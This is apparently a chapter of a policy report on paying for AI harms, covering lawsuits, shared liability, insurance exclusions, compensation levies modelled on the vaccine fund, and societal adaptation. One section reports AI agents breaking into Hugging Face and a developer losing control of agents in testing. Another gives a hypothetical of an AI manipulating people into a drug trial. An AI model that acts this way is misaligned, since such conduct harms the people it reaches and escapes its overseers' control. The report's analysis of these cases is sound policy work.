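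AI makes group claims easier in some cases and harder in others. When one program replaces hundreds of hiring managers, everyone it rejects can raise the same question about it. In 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally let a suit over Workday's hiring software proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. A chatbot has a different conversation with every user, so a court may find that users have too little in common to sue as a group. Lawmakers could make group claims easier by holding developers liable for a model's design, because claimants would then share more of the evidence than if each had to show what happened in her own conversation. They could also set a fixed payment for anyone subjected to an unlawful system. Claimants would then not have to prove that the system caused their individual losses, but the law would risk punishing a small bias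 as heavily as a large one.

Group claims still need a law that recognises the loss. The readers of a closed newspaper don't get a claim by joining together.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show how hard individual causation can be to prove. A family has to show that the chatbot's behaviour, rather than earlier illness or distress, caused the death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one such suit, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy.

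California courts now handle many of these cases in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge decides the shared questions while each family keeps its own claim. The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination suits these cases better than a class action because the conversations differ, though the same design decisions may lie behind them. Settlements could still leave the question of liability unresolved. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, go forward, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

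State governments are suing OpenAI for deception, which requires them to prove what the company promised and what it knew, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. On 14 October, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they weren't. They cite suicides, dangerous medical advice and delusions, and also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida filed a suit in June, so similar claims are now before courts in nine states. OpenAI's published figures on suicidal users will presumably matter to both sides, since they show that the company measured the problem and improved its model.

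### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and "self-serving blog posts".

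OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson points to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July. One company may still have handled a problem badly even if it affects the whole industry.

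California bases its case partly on a law against unfair business practices, which allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two defendants, counting each of the 80 incidents once would bring the total to only $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. On that basis, an appeals court in 2022 upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

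The other legal ground, public nuisance, fits societal harm unusually well. It covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, so the state need not find an individual victim, and the court can order the company to remove the danger. Such claims have had mixed results. Paint manufacturers paid $305 million in 2019 to settle Californian claims over lead in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgement against an opioid manufacturer, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product. Critics fear that such a vague standard lets one judge set policy for an industry. California's case has the advantage of concerning a break-in during OpenAI's own tests rather than the sale of a lawful product.

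### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer can pay at most €10 billion, including insurance, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only €10 million. It would refuse a safeguard that costs €200 million and halves the risk, because the safeguard would reduce that bill by only €5 million.

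Weil proposes to collect the missing money earlier. Sometimes a system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Besides compensating them, the company would pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe, *K* the most the company can pay, and *w* the number of such warning shots expected for each catastrophe. The charge per warning shot should then be

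$$D = \frac{L-K}{w}$$

The company can pay this only if *D* is no larger than *K*.

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Expected frequency | Charge needed for each | Share of expected harm the company bears | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every year | €0.99 billion | 100% | €500 million |
| 100 | Every 10 years | €9.9 billion | 100% | €500 million |
| 10 | Every 100 years | €99 billion (it can pay €10 billion) | 11% | €55 million |

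The table leaves out compensation for the smaller harms and assumes that the safeguard also halves the number of warning shots. The company buys the €200 million safeguard if there are 100 or more warning shots per catastrophe, but not if there are ten. Weil accepts this limit and says that governments may need to approve models before release if warning shots turn out to be rare.

The charge also rewards a company for preventing or hiding warning shots rather than preventing catastrophes. In the first row, a company that spent €50 million concealing nine out of ten warning shots would save €891 million a year in charges without making anyone safer. A court would therefore need to know about near misses that the company has a financial reason to hide, which is what California and OpenAI are arguing about. It would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never occurred. If it overestimated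 the risk tenfold, the charge in the first row would rise from €0.99 billion to €9.9 billion.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A warning shot that caused someone $1 million in harm would then seldom justify more than $9 million in punitive damages. Legislatures could perhaps create a separate penalty, but courts probably can't do all this under existing rules.

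Weil presents liability as a partial solution. It won't produce enough safety research, because competitors also benefit from the results, and it doesn't cover a company that raises the risk of disaster only by helping careless rivals catch up.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should jointly cover the rest, each paying in proportion to its own risk. He takes the idea from American insurance law, under which insurers help pay the claims of a failed competitor. American nuclear operators also share the cost of a large accident, up to a limit.

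Suppose there are four developers. Developer A has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage, and can pay only €10 billion. B, C and D would pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the other €40 billion. A safeguard costing €180 million a year would halve the chance of the damage. On average, it would save each company 0.5% a year of what that company would have to pay if the damage occurred.

| | Payment after a catastrophe | Yearly saving from A's safeguard |
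|---|---|---|
| A | €10 billion | €50 million |
| B | €20 billion | €100 million |
| C | €12 billion | €60 million |
| D | €8 billion | €40 million |
| Total | €50 billion | €250 million |

A won't buy the safeguard alone, because it costs €180 million and saves A only €50 million. But B and C can contribute the remaining €130 million and still save money overall. Without shared liability, the €200 million saved by B, C and D would instead go to the possible victims, who are in no position to organise and pay A to be careful. The companies could also press A to accept audits, or form a mutual insurance fund that charges careless members more. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption so that companies can make such agreements without risking antitrust liability.

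Companies may not cooperate, because each would like the others to pay, and this temptation grows with the number of companies. Company A would also have to let its competitors see enough of its work to judge the danger.

A might take more risks if others share the bill. Friedman's simplest solution is for the others to pay only after A has used up all its assets. A would then owe the same €10 billion as under present law, so its incentive to be careful wouldn't weaken. But he hesitates because bankruptcy might destroy a company with valuable safety expertise or put its models in worse hands. If the others started paying after €5 billion, A's expected bill would fall from €100 million to €50 million a year, and the safeguard would save it only €25 million.

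The formula Friedman suggests for measuring riskiness needs more work. It is based on computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would pay as much as before. If the four developers together can pay €100 billion, they could cover only a small fraction of the losses from a disaster like the coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He also concedes that sharing the damages changes little if courts rarely find the first company liable.

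### How insurers price, cap and exclude AI losses

Companies normally buy insurance against losses short of catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a €1 million AI-related claim. An insurer covering all of them expects to pay 100 claims a year, totalling €100 million, or €10,000 per customer. It also needs capital for years when claims are higher than expected, and its investors want a return on that capital, say 8%.

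If the claims are independent, the insurer receives only about 132 of them even in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. It needs to hold about €32 million in reserve beyond the expected payments, which adds roughly €260 to each premium. If all the companies instead use the same model, and it fails for every one of them in one year out of 100, the average is still €100 million a year, but the bad year costs €10 billion. Holding the other €9.9 billion in reserve would cost €792 million a year, and the premium would rise to about €89,000. This is the extreme case, but partial overlap also makes insurance more expensive, and an insurer often can't find out which of its customers share a model.

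In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes a smaller example from manufacturing, in which a badly adjusted AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one faulty unit. Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects private insurance to work best where the victims are easy to identify and the harm is easy to count, and mentions insurers that are testing cover for chatbot errors.

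An insurer can also cap what it pays. With a limit of €100,000 per customer, the worst year in the example costs €1 billion instead of €10 billion, and each customer has to find the other €900,000. Or it can exclude AI altogether. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered such losses without having priced them. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

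- one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation;
- one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the separate insurance for products and completed work.

A lawyer told Jergler in July that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, though nobody yet knew how many would use them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. The change is far from complete. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not address AI and that the market had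 no clear standard.

The new wording will probably cause disputes. The broadest form excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system able to create content or responses. Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to draft part of a ladder's design, and the ladder collapses. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, while the manufacturer could argue that it arose out of a defective ladder. The vision system in Lyons's example might not count as generative. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but customers also benefit from clear wording.

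Insurance can make products safer if careful companies pay lower premiums. If the developer of the dosing chatbot pays the same premium whatever it does, the second program saves it nothing, and insurance removes the incentive that strict liability created. An insurer could restore that incentive by charging the developer less if it adopts the second program, but the insurer would first need evidence that the program works.

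Lyons compares the current AI exclusions to the hacking exclusions of about twenty years ago, which led to a large market in separate cyber insurance. AI insurance may develop the same way, and faster. In the meantime, someone injured by a small company's chatbot could win in court but collect nothing, because the company's policy excludes the claim and the company has no money of its own.

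## Compensation funds, levies and public support

A no-fault compensation fund could pay someone injured by a small company's chatbot even if the company has no money and its insurance excludes the claim. The injured person would not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the product was defective, but would still have to link the injury to the product, which is the hardest part.

### The American vaccine fund, step by step

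Congress created the best-known fund of this kind, for vaccine injuries, in 1986. Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine were driving manufacturers out of the market, and most of the people who sued were losing. CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, a commentary by the legal scholar Dorit Reiss, describes the fund as a compromise that gave manufacturers limited protection from lawsuits and injured people an easier way to claim.

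*Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) explains that vaccine makers finance the program through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the dose prevents. The combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine therefore brings in $2.25 per dose. The fund covers 16 vaccines, all of which health authorities have recommended for routine use in children or pregnant women.

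An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon symptoms must appear. If a claimant's injury matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), this requires a medical theory connecting the two, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the vaccination and the injury.

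She files her claim against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer. Government staff review her medical records, and one of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the claim. An award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the estate receives $250,000. The fund also pays her lawyer, usually even if she loses, and the lawyer can't take a share of her award.

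Claimants keep a limited right to sue. They must first take any claim above $1,000 to the fund. They can then accept its decision and give up the lawsuit, or reject it and sue. They can also withdraw and sue if the claim is still undecided after 240 days. In court they would have to prove causation and either fault or a defect, and the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

By August 2026 the fund had compensated 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs the fund. Recent claims have succeeded much more often. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 successful claims among the 1,713 decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or 85%. The government had not conceded that it should pay 860 of the successful claims, and most of those were settled,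 so a payment doesn't establish that a vaccine caused the injury.

The fund's weak point is how slowly it decides claims. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they now take two to three years on average. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 official study that found claims filed since 1999 took five and a half years on average, partly because so many claims alleged that vaccines cause autism. More than 3,400 claims were pending in September 2025, or about 425 for each special master.

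The fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, enough for almost 23 years of payments at that year's rate, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the delay. But the law still allows only eight special masters, and the two $250,000 limits haven't changed since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. A bill from Representatives Doggett and Smucker would raise all three limits. A government that copied the levy for AI without hiring enough people to decide claims would probably have the same delays.

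### Versions for AI

Existing funds differ mainly in who pays. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea a year finance the international fund for tanker spills. German motor insurers pay for accidents caused by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and the Dutch state compensates victims of violent crime. New Zealand has the broadest of these schemes, covering almost every accidental injury through levies on employers, workers and vehicle users. In return, people can't sue for compensatory damages over those injuries.

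A 2024 proposal for an EU fund borrows from all of these. Providers of high-risk AI systems would pay into the fund, or distributors would if the provider is outside the EU. It would cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, without proof of a defect. A list of injuries would speed up simple claims. One person could decide these, while three would decide harder claims. Claims for property loss and purely financial loss would stay with the courts, and the fund could perhaps recover its payments from whoever was responsible.

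If such a fund were tied to the AI Act's "high-risk" class, the provider of the hiring program would pay in, but applicants the program wrongly rejected would get nothing unless they became ill. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't in that class, so a family that blames one for a suicide might have no claim.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a narrower fund for regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised trials in which a company tests a product under real conditions while a regulator relaxes some of the rules. Companies normally stay liable for injuries in such trials, but the relaxed rules may make it harder for an injured person to prove fault. Tran would have the state back a no-fault fund for these people, modelled on the vaccine programme, and gives four reasons:

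- the state designs and supervises the trial, so it helps to create the risk;
- injured people wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system;
- small firms, especially in poorer countries, would face lower costs;
- people might trust the trials more if they knew they could get compensation.

The state's involvement is the most convincing of these reasons. Lower costs for small firms are a subsidy, which may be good policy, but the firms aren't owed it. The proposal is also practical, because a regulator can limit total compensation by limiting the size of a trial. If the hiring program processes 3,000 applications in a sandbox and wrongly rejects 1% of the applicants, compensating them at €7,500 each would cost €225,000. Tran leaves open whether the fund would replace lawsuits, whether governments could afford it, and how they would divide the cost with industry.

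### Insurance, nuclear-style pools, or neither

In a 2026 article, Tran examines which cross-border harms a fund or an insurer could handle at all. Tran sorts the harms by how complex they are and how long the response takes, using a scheme from the scholar Louis Pauly.

| Kind of harm | Typical case | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, short | A chatbot's false answer costs a customer money | Private insurers |
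| Simple, long | A reactor accident | Insurers first, then pools and governments |
| Complex, short | A financial crash, or an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure | Neither alone; governments have to act together quickly |
| Complex, long | Environmental decline, or slow damage to public information | Neither, so far |

Nuclear accidents are considered a simple case for compensation because everyone knows which reactor failed. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and all claims go to it. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the reactor is located at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. At those minimums, an accident that did €2 billion of damage would leave €500 million unpaid. People have ten years to claim for property damage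 and, in many countries, thirty for injuries, since cancers can take decades to appear.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the reactor operator. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's model, the start-up is easy to find but may be unable to pay, while the model's developer could pay but may not know the product exists. Tran thinks choosing one party to bear all the liability may be close to impossible. Germany and Austria objected on principle to doing this for nuclear accidents, because it lets a negligent supplier escape liability. The same AI system can also belong in several rows of the table. A biased lending model could deny one applicant a loan this week and, over ten years, change which neighbourhoods can attract businesses.

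The bigger dispute is over public money. Vaccines also protect people who don't take them, so there is a good case for the public to share the cost of vaccine injuries. Tran doubts that this reasoning carries over to AI, which private companies mostly develop for profit. Companies also have less reason to be careful if they keep the profits while the state covers the losses. One answer is for governments to charge companies for guaranteeing their losses. If there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a government will have to pay €500 million, the guarantee is worth about €1 million a year, and giving it to a company for free is a subsidy of that size. But for advanced AI, nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 20.

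### Setting the levy

To set a levy, a fund adds up its expected costs and divides them among the companies that pay in. Let *n* be the number of successful claims in a year, *A* the average award, *L* the lawyers' fees, *C* the cost of staff and medical reviewers, *S* the yearly addition to reserves and *U* the number of users. The charge per user is

$$\frac{nA + L + C + S}{U}$$

Suppose chatbots in one country have 50 million users, and the fund expects 400 successful claims a year averaging €100,000 (all figures invented). Awards come to €40 million. Legal fees add €18 million, or about 31% of payments, the same share that lawyers received from the vaccine fund in 2025. Staff and reserves take €6 million each. The total is €70 million, or €1.40 per user per year. If the chatbots' combined annual revenue is €2.8 billion, the fund could instead collect 2.5% of revenue.

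The two methods charge companies very differently. Suppose company A has 40 million users, most of whom pay nothing, and revenue of €800 million. Company B has 10 million users and revenue of €2 billion.

| | Charge per user | Charge on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | €56 million | €20 million |
| Company B | €14 million | €50 million |

A charge per user matches the risk more closely than a charge on revenue, because a free answer can injure someone as badly as a paid one. But it takes 7% of company A's revenue, and A might respond by closing its free service. A charge on revenue is easier to afford, but company B would then pay for injuries that A's product caused.

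These amounts are small because the example assumes only eight successful claims per million users. With three times as many claims, and lawyers' fees rising in proportion, the charge would be €3.72. A new fund would have to start with a guess and correct it every year. The vaccine fund's figures suggest that a levy can roughly match payouts in the long run. Between 2006 and 2024 the fund paid out about $3.7 billion, or about 66 cents for each of the 5.65 billion doses that companies distributed. About two people received compensation for every million doses.

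### Would companies still take care?

A flat levy gives a company little reason to make its product safer, because the savings go mostly to its competitors. Suppose a company has a tenth of all users, and a €1 million safeguard would prevent €4 million of awards a year. Because the levy would fall for every company, this one would save only €400,000, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

The fund can fix this by making part of the levy depend on each company's own record. If a share *w* of the levy follows the record and the rest follows the number of users, the company saves

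$$\left(w + 0.1(1-w)\right) \times €4\text{ million}$$

With *w* at one half, it saves €2.2 million and buys the safeguard. Even a *w* slightly above one sixth would be enough.

Small companies' claims records are noisy, however. A company that causes one injury a year on average will, by chance, have no claims in 37% of years and three or more in 8%. A fund could average claims over several years or group small companies together. Basing the levy on claims also gives companies a reason to contest them, which brings back the disputes that a no-fault fund is supposed to avoid. It may be better to let people claim without the company's involvement and charge the company afterwards.

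People still dispute causation under a no-fault fund. The vaccine fund dismissed 4,342 claims in 2011 and 2012, presumably most of them about autism. Politics can also affect which injuries its table includes. In 2017, the health secretary added shoulder injuries from injections. A later secretary published a rule in January 2021 to remove them, but the next administration rescinded it. Journalists have since speculated that the current secretary may add autism.

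An AI fund could set clear rules for presuming causation for some injuries. For example, it might presume causation if a chatbot recommended more than the maximum safe dose of a medicine and the user went to hospital with an overdose within two days. No such rule seems possible for a suicide after months of conversation. In those cases, the fund would have to either pay many people whose loss had another cause or investigate each family's history much as a court does.

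Some critics also fear that compensating injuries would replace preventing them. The law that created the vaccine fund also required doctors to report suspected injuries and the government to promote safer vaccines, and a regulator still has to license each vaccine. AI has much weaker versions of these checks, so a fund that replaced lawsuits would remove much of the existing pressure on developers. A fund that still allowed lawsuits for gross carelessness would remove less. Either fund would also collect injury reports from competing products, which no single provider can do, and safety researchers could look for patterns in them.

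### When nobody can make a claim

The young people who never got a first job because of AI can't apply to any of these funds, since nobody knows who they are. A government can still tax AI and spend the money on people in their position.

One option is a tax on use. Amodei suggested in 2025 that about 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. A revenue tax has the advantage of collecting money from companies that make no profit. A company with revenue of €10 billion and a loss of €5 billion would pay €300 million under a 3% revenue tax and nothing under a profit tax. But a revenue tax raises the price of harmless uses, such as a doctor's translation software, as much as the price of harmful ones. A robot tax targets job losses more directly, but tax officials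 would have to define "robot" and decide whether the definition covers tools such as a spreadsheet that saves a clerk two hours a day.

A profit tax spares struggling companies and falls mainly on those gaining most, but companies may avoid it by reporting their profits in another country.

A public wealth fund would own shares or other investments and use the returns for the public. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but did not specify how much AI companies would contribute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested in 2021 that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If AI profits rise sharply while wages stagnate, such a fund would give people a share of the profits. It would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

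The payments would be small for a long time. A fund of €100 billion that earns 4% a year has €4 billion to spend, which is €80 each for 50 million adults. The same money would give €20,000 to each of 200,000 people who had lost their jobs. (Alaska's fund paid $1,000 a person in 2025, but Alaska has a lot of oil money and few people.)

Senator Mark Kelly's plan leans towards targeted support. Leading AI companies would finance a fund to pay for retraining, among other things. The United States had a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, but it stopped taking new cases in July 2022. The programme included wage insurance. If an older worker went from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 one, the government paid half the difference, $4,000 a year, for up to two years. The economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that this helped people return to work sooner and raised their later earnings.

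However, wage insurance depends on a worker's previous wage, and the evidence on young workers points to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. A subsidy for hiring trainees would reach these people better. Because officials cannot tell which jobs AI has removed, the subsidy would also go to some companies that would have hired trainees anyway. That error is acceptable if the alternative is to help nobody until economists agree on what caused the fall in hiring.

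### Adapting to AI that is already in use

Compensation is paid after harm has occurred. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to reduce the damage from an AI capability that people already have, without changing the AI. It argues that controlling the technology at its source will get harder because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards can also fail, and they block good uses along with bad ones.

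Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its consequences into steps and look for places to interrupt it. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can avoid the attack by making staff addresses harder to find, or defend against it by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can remedy the damage, for example if it has already planted false documents among the real ones. For an election, the equivalents might be a law against interference, labels that show where a video came from and, in extreme cases, a new vote.

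The reductions from these steps multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs €200,000, for a total loss of €20 million. If the three steps cut the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success by 30% each, the total falls to about €6.9 million (0.7³ × €20 million). But if AI then triples the number of attempts, the total rises to about €20.6 million, slightly more than the original loss.

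Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep finding new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes absorbing shocks and recovering from them, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Measurement is at an early stage too. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with and adapt to AI risks. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) consider how much a company adds to that capacity, for example by giving customers tools to notice and stop a failing agent. They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what a company offers than of what happens when an agent fails.

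Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the whole idea can treat the technology as inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who have to live with it. They note that technology companies already use the word "resilience" to publicise their charitable projects and to argue against regulation. Shifting responsibility in this way can be expensive. If criminals use cloned voices to rob people by phone, and protecting each of 50 million bank customers costs €2 a year, the customers pay €100 million a year through their bank charges and the developer pays nothing. If the developer could have prevented most of the fraud with a €10 million filter, society has spent ten times that amount in a single year.

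The objection to downstream adaptation is much weaker once anyone can download a model that clones voices. No filter will then stop the fraud, and a bank that refuses to adapt on principle leaves its customers exposed. Banks and others downstream also tend to do too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. If a bank spends €1 million on tracing stolen money, it might save all banks together €5 million but itself only €300,000, so it won't fund the work alone.

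The people who adapt don't have to pay for it themselves. A levy on developers could fund the tracing system, just as vaccine makers fund compensation for injuries that government staff assess. The government would still have to decide how much of the fraud comes from each developer's models, and a company that published a model three years ago may no longer exist to pay the levy.
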